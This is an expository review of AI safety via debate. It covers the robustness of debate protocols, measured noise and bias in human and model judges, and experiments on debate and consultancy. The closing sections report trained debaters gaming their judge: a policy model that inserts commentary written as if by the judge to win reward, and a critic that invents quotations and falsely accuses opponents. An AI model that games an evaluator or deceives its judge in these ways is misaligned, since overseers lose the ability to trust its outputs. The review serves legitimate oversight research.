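The digits experiment avoided false alarms by treating the classifier's answers as correct and looking them up in a table, so they never varied. The plan was robust to changes in about 30 per cent of its answers for a typical image, so the classifier named the right digit on about 80 per cent of that image's views. A prover that recorded the true digit for every view would disagree with the classifier on the other 20 per cent or so. It would reach the right conclusion, but its chance of passing 76 checks would be less than one in ten million because it didn't reproduce the classifier's mistakes.

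### What repeated judging repairs

Random errors are easy to fix with a majority vote. If seven people judge each leaf independently and each has a 2 per cent chance of error, the majority is wrong about five times in a million. An honest Alice then has about a 98 per cent chance of surviving all 3,067 runs. This requires about 21,500 judgments, but the developer could reduce the total to about 3,400 by asking the other six people only when the first judgment goes against her. These figures assume that the judges don't tend to make the same mistakes.

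Now suppose the 2 per cent are particular leaf claims that most people get wrong. A panel then gives the same wrong answers as a single judge, and an honest Alice loses whenever the debate reaches one of these claims. A dishonest Bob can make this happen more often by ignoring the prescribed probabilities and steering the debate towards a leaf he knows people misjudge. The developer could prevent this steering by having a trusted program draw the subclaim, which requires only the weights from the sensitivity calculation. Alice's losses would then reflect the judge's average error on the leaves this procedure reaches.

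Alice could avoid the false alarms by predicting the judge's mistakes and giving the same wrong answers, which counts as honest under the theorem. But this can make her argument too sensitive. Suppose that 66 of the 99 papers support the assumption, but people wrongly think five of those 66 don't. If Alice names only the 61 that people accept, 12 wrong answers are enough to remove her majority. The sensitivity rises from 3.9 to 5.1, so her true claim would fail if the limit were 4. Training would also reward her for telling people what they already believe about those five papers.

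### Can polling make a task robust?

*How to Avoid Debate* suggests that rephrasing questions or polling several people could make many natural tasks robust. The paper lists a formal version of this idea as an open problem. The program with 1,000 functions shows why making tasks robust is harder than it sounds.

Suppose that 101 people judge each function and $M$ takes the majority for each, so $M$ now asks 101,000 questions. Reversing the conclusion requires changing 51 people's answers about the same function, so the plan tolerates any 50 changed answers, or about 0.05 per cent of the total. At that level, the spot-check protocol needs about 4,000 judgments, while judging each function once takes only 1,000. Polling makes the argument worse by Li and colleagues' measure, because its sensitivity rises from 1,000 to about 1,980 if all the raters agree.

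Rephrasing the questions gives a similar result. If $M$ asks about each function in three different ways and takes the majority answer, the conclusion can be reversed by changing just two of the 3,000 answers, both about the same function.

Polling and rephrasing can both make the oracle more accurate, but the argument's conclusion still holds only if every function passes.

To make the argument itself robust, Alice needs evidence in which no small group of leaves decides the outcome. Brown-Cohen and colleagues describe a similar approach to code review, in which Alice provides enough tests to make it likely that the code works, even if Bob doubts that any single test proves much. As an invented example, suppose she offers 1,000 tests of the whole program, designed so that any bug would make at least a tenth of them fail. $M$ could then accept the program if more than 950 tests pass. If all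 1,000 pass, 50 results would have to be wrong to reverse the conclusion, so the sensitivity is 20 instead of 1,000. Designing such tests is hard, and polling more people about the results doesn't make it easier.

Some claims may have no argument that survives a few wrong leaves. Li and colleagues call their restriction to robust arguments natural, because an argument that depends on every one of many fuzzy judgments deserves suspicion. Yet the research agent in their opening example could break the rule about subgroup statistics in a small part of a long project. The obvious way to argue that it followed all its rules is to show that no step broke any of them, and the sensitivity of that argument equals the number of steps. Unless Alice can find a more robust argument, the protocol rejects her claim even if the agent did nothing wrong. *How to Avoid Debate* leaves open which realistic oversight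 tasks meet its robustness condition.

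## Measured noise and bias in human judgment

A robust argument can tolerate errors on its leaf claims up to a margin. Whether real arguments stay within that margin depends on how often people misjudge small claims and whether they make the same mistakes. Psychologists, legal scholars and conference organisers have measured both, mostly without debate in mind.

### Bias squared plus noise squared

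Suppose many people estimate a quantity whose true value somebody knows. Their bias is the average of their errors, and their noise is the standard deviation of those errors. The mean squared error (MSE) is then exactly

$$\text{MSE}=\text{bias}^2+\text{noise}^2.$$

In Behavioral Scientist's *A Conversation with Daniel Kahneman About ‘Noise’*, the psychologist Daniel Kahneman calls this equation trivial but extremely important. After a career studying bias, he found that insurance underwriters disagreed widely about the same case, and he was struck by how little people knew about the problem. He suspected that noise is often a larger source of error than bias.

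In debate, bias is more dangerous than noise, even where it is smaller, because a dishonest debater needs to predict the judge's errors. Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein, in *Noise and the Two Kinds of Error*, an extract from their 2021 book *Noise*, compare judges to teams at a shooting arcade. A biased team's shots land together but off target, so an onlooker can predict where the next one will go.

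The equation also works for a yes-or-no leaf claim if a right answer scores 1, a wrong one scores 0, and the target is 1. If a share $p$ of raters are right, the squared noise is $p(1-p)$ and the squared bias is $(1-p)^2$. They add up to $1-p$, the share who are wrong. The squared noise is 0.24 whether 60 or 40 per cent of raters are right, but the squared bias is 0.16 in the first case and 0.36 in the second. The majority of a large panel of independent raters would almost always be right in the first case and wrong in the second.

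For debate, judges' bias has to be measured question by question. If raters overlook real flaws in one kind of study and imagine flaws in another, their errors may average to zero across both kinds, but a debater who presents only one kind will face a heavily biased judge.

Kahneman and his co-authors also distinguish three kinds of noise, which strategy+business' *How noisy is your company* illustrates:

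- **Level noise** is a difference in people's average responses, as when some judges hand down harsher sentences than others.
- **Pattern noise** is a difference in how people respond to a specific case, as when underwriters price the same policy differently.
- **Occasion noise** is variation within one person, such as a radiologist who reads the same mammogram differently on different days.

All three kinds of noise are random if a protocol draws a new rater for each judgment. But if a debater knows which rater will decide, the debater can predict that rater's habitual severity and reactions to certain cases, and exploit them like a bias. Only occasion noise remains random to the debater. In an interview quoted in Conversable Economist's *Bias Has Been Overestimated at the Expense of Noise* (2019), Kahneman describes noise as randomness, especially among people who are supposed to be interchangeable.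 The random oracle of Theorem 6.2 treats raters as interchangeable, so a developer who relies on it should choose the rater only after the debaters have fixed the leaf claim.

An organisation can measure noise with a noise audit, in which several professionals judge the same case independently. The audit doesn't require knowing the correct answers, so it avoids Wei Dai's objection to measuring $\varepsilon$. But without correct answers to compare against, it cannot detect an error that everyone shares.

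### Two committees for one paper

Organisers of the NeurIPS machine-learning conference have twice tested how consistently its reviewers judge papers. In 2014, they sent about a tenth of the 1,678 submissions to two independent committees. *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (Cortes and Lawrence, 2021) reports that the committees disagreed on 43 of the 166 papers that completed the process, or 25.9 per cent. One committee accepted 43 papers and the other 44, but only 22 papers were accepted by both.

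The 2021 organisers repeated the experiment with 882 papers. Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues (2023) report in *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* that the committees disagreed on 203 of them, or 23.0 per cent. Committees that accepted papers at random at the same rate would have disagreed on 35.1 per cent. The other committee did not accept about half of the papers that one committee accepted. The 23.0 per cent figure includes 118 papers that were counted as agreements because their authors withdrew them after seeing the first reviews. Without those papers, the disagreement rate is 26.6 per cent.

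*The Review Lottery* (Huang, 2026) estimates disagreement at another conference, ICLR, by simulating pairs of committees from public scores for 2017 to 2025. The simulated committees disagreed on 20 to 25 per cent of papers, with no robust trend over time. The work is exploratory, and the method somewhat overstated consistency when Huang checked it against the 2021 experiment with four reviewers per paper.

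Much of this disagreement concerned borderline papers. The organisers of the 2021 experiment asked the area chairs, who oversee the reviewers, about papers on which the two committees had disagreed. In 48 per cent of responses, the chairs said the paper could have been either accepted or rejected. In other cases, one committee had found an incorrect proof or a methodological flaw that the other had missed. On 24 papers, each committee was unanimous but the two reached opposite decisions, so unanimity within one committee did not guarantee that another would agree. Ethics flags were even less consistent, as one committee flagged 23 papers for ethics review and the other 22, with only three in common.

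Cortes and Lawrence also split the variance of the 2014 scores into three parts. A component common to all of a paper's reviewers accounted for 1.28, each reviewer's general generosity or severity for 0.24, and each reviewer's particular opinion of the paper for 1.27. In Kahneman's terms, level noise was small, and pattern and occasion noise together were about as large as the common component.

Averaging seems to have removed less of this noise than it should have. If the particular opinions were independent, the average scores of two committees of three would have a correlation of about 0.75, but the observed correlation was 0.55. The model's prediction for two single reviewers is 0.50, and Cortes and Lawrence consider the observed correlation consistent with their model because they compare it with that figure. On these figures, three reviewers reduced noise only as much as one or two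 independent reviewers would. Discussion within a committee could explain this, since reviewers move towards each other's scores, but in 2021 the correlation was almost the same before discussion (0.575) as after it (0.586). Whatever the cause, the result is evidence against the independence that both Condorcet's theorem and the sampling step in Theorem 6.2 assume.

These reviewers were specialists, so expertise had not removed the noise. Their accuracy is harder to judge than their consistency. Cortes and Lawrence point out that two committees that chose papers by the number of references would agree with each other and still choose badly. As a rough measure of a paper's influence, Cortes and Lawrence used its citations seven years later. The correlation between score and influence was 0.05 among 414 accepted papers, which is not statistically distinguishable from zero, but lower scores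 did go with fewer citations among rejected papers.

### Criticisms the size of a leaf claim

Deciding whether to accept a paper is a much larger judgment than a leaf claim, and it has no agreed right answer. *Learning Checklists to Reduce Lottery Effects in Scientific Peer Review* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to leaf claims by splitting the 2021 reviews into single criticisms. It calls a criticism concrete if the reviewed paper can settle it, such as a complaint that an experiment omits a certain comparison. A language model checked 5,527 concrete criticisms of 101 papers. It found passages contradicting 18.2 per cent of them, confirmed 34.1 per cent, and reached no clear verdict on the rest.

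If errors this common all favoured one side, they could overturn a two-thirds majority, since that takes flipping only about 17 per cent of the answers. But the true error rate may be lower, because the model read the published papers, not the submissions that the reviewers had seen. Most of the contradicted criticisms were about missing material, which authors may have added because a reviewer asked for it.

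Criticisms that both committees made were contradicted about as often as those that only one made. Taken at face value, this means agreement between independent experts was no evidence that they were right, as you would expect if their errors were systematic. But the same problem with the published versions makes this hard to interpret. Authors are probably most likely to fix an omission when both committees complain about it, and the check would then count both complaints as mistakes.

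The study's other findings are more encouraging for debate. On average, each reviewer raised only a fifth of the issues that a paper's reviewers raised between them, and 81 per cent of issues were each raised by only one reviewer. Reviewers therefore differ partly because they notice different things. In a debate, Bob names the possible flaw, and the judge only has to check it.

Liu and colleagues tested a similar kind of help on 20 people. Each participant ranked two sets of three NeurIPS papers, and for one set they had a checklist of questions that a language model had already answered. The rankings were compared with the papers' order at the conference. Without the checklist, people put 48 per cent of pairs in the wrong order, with squared bias and squared noise both at 0.24. With it, they got 22 per cent wrong, and squared bias fell to 0.057 and squared noise to 0.16. Averaging three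 unaided people would have reduced the error only to 0.32, still higher than for one person with the checklist, because averaging leaves the bias in place.

The experiment was small, and it measured agreement with earlier reviewers instead of truth. The model that filled in the checklist also had no incentive to mislead. A shared presentation can introduce bias even without such an incentive. When Liu and colleagues simulated reviewers with language models, the conference's official checklist reduced noise as much as their own checklist did, but it shifted the average score further from that of unaided reviewers.

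### Trial judges and irrelevant numbers

Trial judges are trained to ignore irrelevant information. Guthrie, Rachlinski and Wistrich (2001), in *Inside the Judicial Mind*, tested 167 US federal magistrate judges for five known biases:

- anchoring, in which a number someone has just seen pulls their estimate towards it
- framing, in which a choice depends on whether the description emphasises gains or losses
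- hindsight bias, in which an outcome seems more predictable once it has happened
- the inverse fallacy, which confuses the probability of the evidence given guilt with the probability of guilt given the evidence
- egocentric bias, in which people overrate themselves

All five biases had a significant effect on the judges. The judges seemed somewhat less prone than laypeople to framing and the inverse fallacy, so expertise may have helped with those two. They answered a brief questionnaire at an educational conference, according to *Judging by Heuristic*, a shorter account of the study. They therefore had less time and less at stake than in court.

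The same researchers later focused on anchoring in *Can Judges Make Reliable Numeric Judgments?* (Rachlinski, Wistrich and Guthrie, 2015), in which more than 600 trial judges in three countries decided hypothetical cases. The judges gave shorter sentences when they had to state them in months instead of years. They awarded more compensation after learning that the law capped awards, and the order in which they saw criminal cases affected their sentences. Even a plaintiff's mention of an award seen on a television court show influenced them.

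Anchoring can cause random or systematic error, depending on where the anchor comes from. If judges happen to see different numbers in different cases, some awards come out too high and others too low, which looks like noise. If Alice supplies the number, it pulls every judge in the direction she wants, so averaging across a panel that reads her argument won't remove the error. Her opponent may not be able to cancel it by offering a competing anchor. The researchers report on the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy that this is ineffective because people tend to focus on one of the two anchors. They are more hopeful about limits set in advance, such as sentencing guidelines. A debate designer could similarly fix the range and units of an answer before the debaters speak.

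Rachlinski and colleagues also argue that a judge constructs an award from the case and its context, rather than reporting, with some error, a stable number she already has in mind. If so, the oracle's raters have a fixed probability of answering yes to a question, as Theorem 6.2 requires, only if the question includes its whole context.

### Invalid arguments with believable conclusions

Belief bias, the bias that most worried Irving and colleagues in 2018, concerns judging whether a conclusion follows from two premises, a task about as small as a leaf claim can be. Consider this argument: "All flowers have petals. All roses have petals. Therefore, all roses are flowers." The conclusion is true but doesn't follow, because the premises alone would allow roses to be some other thing with petals.

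Trippas, Kellen and colleagues (2018), in *Characterizing belief bias in syllogistic reasoning*, reproduce the results of a classic experiment from 1983 by Jonathan Evans and colleagues. Participants accepted arguments as valid at these rates:

| | Believable conclusion | Unbelievable conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Valid argument | 92% | 46% |
| Invalid argument | 92% | 8% |

People accepted invalid arguments as often as valid ones when the conclusion was believable. Psychologists long took this to mean that people reason better about conclusions they don't believe. In 2010, Chad Dube and colleagues argued that the apparent difference was an artefact of the statistics. If a believable conclusion makes people readier to accept any argument, they will call nearly every argument valid, so acceptance rates for valid and invalid arguments can't differ much, though people may be just as able to tell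 the two apart.

Trippas and colleagues tested this on 22 studies with 993 participants and found that, overall, believability did not change people's ability to distinguish valid from invalid arguments, although the effect varied with reasoning ability. The general tendency to accept believable conclusions remained after the correction, and it is a systematic error that a judge who has to answer yes or no will make.

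The correction suggests a partial remedy. If, for example, 90 per cent of raters accepted valid arguments for a believable conclusion and 70 per cent accepted invalid ones, a majority vote would accept both, but the share of raters accepting each would still differ. $M$ could use that share, provided that someone knew how believable the conclusion was and what shares to expect for valid and invalid arguments.

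Group discussion doesn't reliably improve judgment. Massolo, Traversi and Alfonso (2024), in *Belief Bias in Individual and Collective Reasoning*, had Argentinian students judge syllogisms alone or in groups of three to five. In their first study, with 239 students, groups did better than individuals on valid arguments (81 per cent correct against 68) but worse on invalid arguments with believable conclusions (about 50 per cent against 61). A second study found no significant difference between groups and individuals on invalid arguments.

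This contrasts with results on the Wason selection task, a logic puzzle about which cards to turn over to test a rule. Massolo and colleagues cite an experiment in which about 9 per cent of people solved it alone and 70 per cent in groups, mainly because members exchanged arguments. Someone who sees the answer can demonstrate it to the others. But when everyone in a group finds a conclusion plausible, perhaps no one looks for a counterexample. In debate, Bob is assigned to look for one. The student groups gave no one that role, so their failure is weak evidence about debate.

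Choosing cleverer judges, as the 2018 debate paper suggested, may not be a simple solution. One theory that Trippas and colleagues describe predicts that prior beliefs have a stronger influence on cleverer people. Replacing people with a reward model may not solve the problem either. *Language models, like humans, show content effects on reasoning tasks* reports that language models also judge arguments partly by their content.

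### Easy questions and chosen questions

People judge many small claims very accurately. *Is clinical, musculoskeletal pain associated with poorer logical reasoning?* found that participants correctly judged 99 per cent of syllogisms in which belief and logic agreed, and an earlier study found 97 per cent. Comparing two entries in a table or checking whether a paper cites a certain work may be just as easy once a debater has pointed to the right line. If judges were this accurate and their errors were independent, a small panel would almost never be wrong.

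When belief and logic conflicted, accuracy was 55 per cent, compared with 43 per cent in the earlier study. A majority vote does more harm than good when accuracy is below 50 per cent, as it was in the earlier study but not in the later one.

None of these studies included an opponent who gained from the judge's mistakes. The conference papers were ordinary submissions. The researchers who tested trial judges and students chose questions likely to expose a bias, but they relied on theories about people in general. They did not keep searching for questions that a particular group of raters would get wrong, as a debater in training has reason to do. The error rates in these studies could therefore be far lower than those on the induced distribution.

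## Experiments with people and models judging debates

Unlike ordinary measurements of judgment, debate experiments include an opponent. In most, two debaters argue about a question whose answer the researchers know, and a judge, either a person or a weaker AI model, picks a side. Researchers usually compare debate with consultancy, in which a single adviser argues for one answer and nobody replies. Some experiments found that debate made judges much more accurate, others found no effect, and in one, judges did better with two advisers who never answered each other. The experiments differ in what judges could see, what they already knew, how capable they were, and whether the debaters had been trained to win.

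### Evidence the judge cannot see

Early experiments used questions about long stories that judges could not read in full. In 2022, Alicia Parrish and colleagues had people argue for rival answers, and found that one or two turns of debate did not make judges significantly more accurate. In 2023, Julian Michael and colleagues found that debate beat consultancy when the debaters were skilled people who could read a text hidden from the judge, but not when the debaters were GPT-4. Akbir Khan and colleagues reported gains in judge accuracy with AI debaters in 2024, again with a hidden text. Also in 2024, Zachary Kenton and colleagues tested judges who had all the information that the debaters had, and found that debate did not reliably make them more accurate than answering alone.

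In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) infer from this history that some of the gains came from debaters finding evidence for the judge, rather than from the judge checking claims better. This matters for leaf claims because the rater who decides whether a caffeine study is flawed already has the study in front of her. Experiments with a hidden text show that debaters can point a judge to a decisive passage, but they provide much less evidence about whether she then judges it correctly.

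### What people believed beforehand

A judge who picks the right answer after a debate may have already known it. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) controlled for this by asking people what they believed before they read anything. The 507 participants judged claims about ten scientific and technological developments that few people know well, such as supersonic airliners. Each person chose between a true and a false statement and rated their confidence. In the main condition, they then read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 and chose again.

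About half the participants in each condition held a false general belief about their topic, for instance that supersonic aircraft had never existed. The researchers could therefore count changes of mind in both directions, and no condition could do better just because its participants were better informed.

Debate raised accuracy from 41.3 to 57.6 per cent (from 38 to 53 right answers among 92 people), while consultancy left it almost unchanged, at 51.3 per cent before and 48.8 per cent after. The rise under debate is statistically significant, but this group happened to start below 50 per cent, and people who are guessing will drift back towards 50 per cent if they guess again. The final score of 53 out of 92 is not clearly better than guessing, and in samples this small the nine-point difference between the two groups' final scores could also be due to chance. The experiment supports the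 claim that debate corrects more wrong beliefs than it creates, but it doesn't show that people are reliable judges afterwards.

Participants were more often right when they were more confident. Across the people who judged debates alone or in groups, 61.3 per cent were right after the debate. Among judgments made with a confidence of at least 85 out of 100, 75 per cent were right, but these made up only 28 per cent of the total. Keeping only these judgments, much as Irving and colleagues suggested in 2018, would have meant discarding most of the total, and a quarter of those kept would still have been wrong.

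Carro and colleagues also tested groups. Two to four people read a debate, answered separately, and then discussed it for up to ten minutes with a neutral coordinator. The discussion did not improve accuracy, which was 63.0 per cent before it and 62.2 per cent after. Discussion had also failed to help the Argentinian students with invalid syllogisms. The researchers calculated the effect of voting from answers they had already collected, without running separate voting sessions. The majority's accuracy rose from 43.1 per cent before the debate to 62.5 per cent after, but most of that gain came from the debate, since individuals in the same pool reached 61.3 per cent. Counting votes added about one point, and weighting them by confidence added about four.

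Judges may also start out believing that the AI system is usually right. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026), in *Confirmation Bias*, studied people in this position. In a pilot, 192 participants answered difficult two-choice questions after chatting with GPT-3.5. The model alone was right 75 per cent of the time and the people it assisted 69 per cent. Participants who also read one argument for each answer, a debate of a single turn, scored 73 per cent, no better than if they had accepted whatever the model told them.

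In their main experiment, which had no debate, Recchia and colleagues recruited 106 freelancers to answer 48 questions each on contract law, evidence law, surgery and translation from Lojban, an invented language. Everyone saw an answer from GPT-4 and could check it online, and half also received the model's suggestions about what to look up. The suggestions gave no overall advantage. Recchia and colleagues report that people in both groups became more confident in the model's answers after their research, even when the answers were wrong. Irving hoped to estimate how often raters are wrong by comparing their judgments with those of experts who have more time. The freelancers were not experts, but their results show that extra time for checking can make people more confident in a wrong answer.

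Deference can also make an oversight method look better than it is. In 2022, Samuel Bowman and colleagues reported that people working with a language model outscored both the model alone and people alone. Recchia and colleagues reanalysed the conversations about factual questions and found that they averaged 4.5 turns when the answer was right and 5.6 when it was wrong. This fits a strategy in which people answer when they know the answer and otherwise accept the model's. That strategy beats either party alone, even if nobody catches any of the model's mistakes. A judge can't simply defer in a debate, because Alice and Bob disagree, but a judge who doesn't understand the subject can still side with whichever of them sounds more expert.

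### Style and length

*AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026) tests how much a debater can achieve by sounding more expert. The researchers, at Brown University, used language models to generate 68 debates about four detective stories. In each debate, one side accuses the culprit and the other accuses an innocent suspect. Four debates are plain. In the other 64, one side uses one of four devices: anchoring the judge on early information, logical fallacies, jargon, or length. Each device supports the true accusation in half of its debates and the false one in the rest. Each of the 369 participants read one debate, without having read the story, and named the suspect they thought was guilty.

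Overall, the devices moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used them (95 per cent confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2). The estimates for the four devices ranged from 7.1 points for fallacies to 11.1 for length. None was statistically significant by itself, because only a fraction of the participants saw each device. The longer speeches also included an extra supporting reason, so the effect of length isn't purely one of style.

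A shift of this size could turn a majority vote against the truth. If 55 per cent of judges would side with the honest debater in a plain debate, losing 8.6 points to the opponent's style would leave 46.4 per cent.

The researchers measured the 8.6 points using rhetoric they had selected for its effect. They tried each manipulated debate on six language models and kept it only if at least one model moved towards the manipulated side and none moved away. Otherwise they generated a new version. Ordinary rhetoric might therefore have less influence on people. However, training debaters would select rhetoric far more aggressively, based on the verdicts of the judge they actually face.

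The opponent also couldn't reply to the manipulated speeches, because Liu and colleagues rewrote only one side's speeches and left the other debater answering the originals. In a live debate, Bob could have pointed out the fallacy, and there is some sign that this would help. The 88 participants who correctly identified the manipulated side chose it 48 per cent of the time, compared with 63 per cent for everyone else, though they may have been more careful readers.

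Speaking order was associated with an even larger difference. People named the culprit 63 per cent of the time when the side accusing him spoke first, and 41 per cent when it spoke second. Liu and colleagues attribute this difference to the order. However, each story kept the same order in all its versions, so the comparison is between one pair of stories and another, and one pair may have been harder to solve.

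Overall, the accuracy of these verdicts was close to chance, whereas the participants in Carro and colleagues' experiment improved after reading a debate. The two results are compatible. Carro and colleagues compared people's judgments before and after a debate. Liu and colleagues compared one debate with another and had no group that judged the case without a debate, so their results can't show whether debate helps. Their participants also depended on the debaters for every fact about the case. Participants whose written explanations focused on physical evidence were right 77 per cent of the time, against 46 per cent for the others who gave explanations. This suggests that some of the debates contained enough information for readers to solve the case if they focused on the physical evidence.

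The amount of information may persuade people more than any rhetorical device. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with human persuaders in nearly 19,000 text conversations, mostly about British policy questions. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, all at least semi-finalists in major international competitions. The debaters chose the topics and had about eight hours of paid preparation, but the AI systems still moved people's opinions 4.6 points further on a 100-point scale. In another experiment, AI was more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising money for Save the Children.

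The AI systems wrote an average of 294 words per reply, and the debaters wrote 54. The returning debaters were still 4.1 points behind after eight hours of coaching, which included practice against the AI that had beaten them. The gap disappeared only when Hackenburg and colleagues slowed the AI to human writing speed and limited it to about 51 words per reply (difference 0.0 points, interval −1.7 to 1.6).

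Nobody argued back in these conversations, and policy opinions have no agreed right answer, so the results don't give an error rate for debate judges. They do suggest that limiting how much each debater writes is a practical defence, because a designer can do it without knowing which claims are false or which biases the judge has.

### Models as judges

Ratings from people are slow and expensive, so developers often use a model as the judge. Carro and colleagues had eight models judge their debates, with mixed results. With no instructions about what to believe, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9 to 90.4 per cent. Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3 to 79.0 per cent, which could be due to chance, and Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, fell from 72.3 to 47.5 per cent.

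The contrast in the paper's title partly reflects a difference in prior knowledge. People started near 50 per cent accuracy because they didn't know the facts. The leading models probably knew them already, so they could learn little from a debate but could still be persuaded to give up a right answer. Even after debate lowered its accuracy, Claude Sonnet 4 was more accurate than the people who had gained from debate.

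Carro and colleagues imitated people with false beliefs by instructing models to hold such beliefs. Under this instruction, Claude Sonnet 4 chose the true statement 13.1 per cent of the time before the debate and 8.1 per cent after it. When instructed to hold a true belief, it chose the true statement 91.4 per cent of the time before and 93.4 per cent after. Debate therefore seemed to strengthen whichever belief the model started with, perhaps because each debate contained arguments for both. Gemini 2.5 Pro, by contrast, improved from 3.5 to 20.2 per cent when it started with a false belief. The researchers also told the models to change their minds if they met strong enough reasons, so these figures partly reflect how each model resolves conflicting instructions.

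A panel of models is less useful when its members make the same mistakes. Increasing a panel from three judges to seven did not significantly improve its accuracy. When all seven were copies of Claude Sonnet 4, judges in the minority gave up a correct answer in 16.5 per cent of cases where they had one, but switched from a wrong answer to the correct one in only 8.6 per cent. In panels that mixed models and gave them different personas, they gave up a correct answer in 11.1 per cent of cases and adopted it in 27.8 per cent, and discussion improved accuracy from 58.3 to 64.3 per cent. The experiment can't separate the effect of different models from that of different personas, but both make it less likely that all the judges make the same mistake.

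The judge's skill relative to Bob's matters. Elasky and colleagues tested five pairs of models on programming problems and visual logic puzzles, with the stronger model in each pair debating and the weaker one judging. Alice proposes a solution, and Bob says whether he agrees. The judge sees the full problem and the solution, so Bob has no hidden evidence to reveal. In three pairs, judges scored 7 to 16 points higher with debate than with consultancy. The score, macro-F1, gives equal weight to recognising right and wrong solutions. Most of the gain came from judges accepting fewer wrong solutions. In the other two pairs, debate made no difference.

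Debate helped only if Bob was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and if the judge checked what he said. In the pairs where debate failed, judges stopped checking once Bob took part. One such judge, gpt-oss-20B, verified the solution in 67 to 82 per cent of its correct verdicts under consultancy, but in only 16 to 31 per cent under debate, when it mostly summarised what the debaters had said. Elasky and colleagues regard this explanation as a hypothesis because they tested only five pairs. The three pairs in which debate helped were also the most capable, which could fully explain why it helped them.

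Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, found debate much less useful. They took 620 expert-level science and general-knowledge questions on which two strong models disagreed and exactly one was right. Weaker models that judged debates between the two were right 49.2 per cent of the time, no better than picking an answer at random. Judges who read separate advice from each strong model, with no exchange between them, were right 57.0 per cent of the time.

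Jiang and colleagues propose having the experts cooperate instead. The experts look for the crux of their disagreement and may change their minds, and judges then reach 62.1 per cent. But the judge contributes very little to this result. The experts agreed on at least 96 per cent of questions, and when they did, one judge whose decisions the researchers tracked accepted the agreed answer in 605 of 607 cases. That judge would almost certainly have accepted a false answer too if both experts had agreed on it. Jiang and colleagues assume that the experts are honest and concede that their method is as vulnerable as debate if they are not. The method reduces the harm from a poor judge by making the judge's verdict matter less, which works only when the experts don't need supervision.

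The roles of the debaters may explain why Elasky and colleagues' judges gained from debate and Jiang and colleagues' judges did not. Elasky and colleagues' Bob could say he agreed with Alice, so his objections were informative. In Jiang and colleagues' debates, both sides had to defend their first answer for five turns even if they came to doubt it, so the judge learned nothing from a continued objection. Jiang and colleagues' judges were also very weak, answering only about 20 per cent of the questions correctly without help. With a stronger judge, the advantage of cooperation over debate disappeared.

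A Bob who reports his honest opinion is a convenient assumption in an experiment. In training, the reward goes to a Bob who wins.

### Debaters trained to win

In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind studied what happens to a judge when debaters learn from its verdicts. RLAIF is reinforcement learning in which an AI judge supplies the reward, and reward hacking means raising the reward without doing the task better. The researchers trained a version of Gemini 2.5 Flash on competition-style mathematics problems, with the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as a fixed judge. The judge assessed each of Alice's solutions eight times, and her reward was the share of verdicts in her favour. Alice worked alone in one setup, and in another Bob criticised her solution and received the rest of the reward.

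Trained without a critic, Alice learned to exploit the judge. Its reward kept rising while its answers became less accurate. By 30 per cent of the way through training, about 90 per cent of its solutions contained commentary written as if by the judge or an absent critic. Averaging eight verdicts did not prevent this, because the same model read the same misleading text each time.

With Bob present, the judge's verdicts kept agreeing with the true answers for much longer. Alice's accuracy peaked at 74.7 per cent, compared with 72.6 per cent when she worked alone, and didn't fall afterwards. A model trained on the true answers reached 77.3 per cent. The improvement at the peak is modest. Kenton and colleagues put more weight on the stability, because a developer without true answers couldn't tell when to stop training.

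These results depended on limiting Bob's criticisms to 150 words. In preliminary runs without a limit, Bob wrote longer and longer attacks and won almost every debate. Alice was right most of the time, so he must have been defeating many correct solutions. In the terms of the theorems, completeness failed because the judge was biased towards long criticisms. Kenton and colleagues think that debaters will exploit the judge unless designers restrict them. However, an honest Bob may need more than 150 words to explain a subtle error.

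Bob became more dishonest when the judge was weaker. Kenton and colleagues turned off the judge's step-by-step reasoning and kept its replies under 50 words. Bob then learned to invent quotations and to accuse Alice falsely of misreading the problem, and the judge was easily swayed. Letting Alice reply raised accuracy a great deal, almost to the level debate had reached with the normal judge. Elasky and colleagues had found that replies added nothing, but their Bob had never learned to bluff. Kenton and colleagues also saw no benefit from a reply when they used their normal judge.

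An honest Bob may also know the truth but fail to convince the judge. In a separate test, Kenton and colleagues trained Bob with the correct answers. He learned to classify Alice's solutions accurately himself, but made only slow progress when his reward depended on the judge reaching the right verdict. They suspect that the judge was too stubborn or too noisy. Soundness in the theorems requires the judge to reject the bad step once Bob points to it, and this judge often seems not to have done so.

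Other attempts to optimise debaters had different results. As Kenton and colleagues describe it, a similar experiment by Wells and colleagues in 2026 raised Alice's accuracy, but Bob learned to win with spurious criticisms and reward hacking got worse. The two experiments are hard to compare because Wells and colleagues restricted the model's reasoning and used a model that could already solve most of its problems before training. Gould and colleagues approximated training by generating several speeches and keeping the best. A round of criticism improved accuracy, but selecting for more persuasive criticism added little.

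### Whole answers instead of leaf claims

None of these experiments measured how often judges are wrong about isolated leaf claims chosen by debaters trained to win. The judges instead decided who committed a crime, which of two statements was true, or whether a whole solution was correct. Carro and colleagues acknowledge that their debaters argued for assigned statements, so their results describe average performance rather than the worst claims a debater could find. Liu and colleagues told their debaters which devices to use and did not test whether training would produce them.

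The DeepMind experiment comes closest, since its judge faced debaters who had learned from its verdicts. But that judge was a model, and it had to decide whether Alice's final answer was right. Her answer could be correct even if Bob exposed a flaw in her reasoning, so the judge might have to solve the problem itself. In the protocols with guarantees, the judge has to decide only whether the disputed step is valid.

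An experiment that records only the winner of each debate can't measure the judge's accuracy on leaf claims. Suppose 20 per cent of verdicts are wrong. If Bob found the flaw in every one of those debates and the judge dismissed it, her leaf judgments are at fault. If Bob never found the flaw, all her leaf judgments may have been correct.

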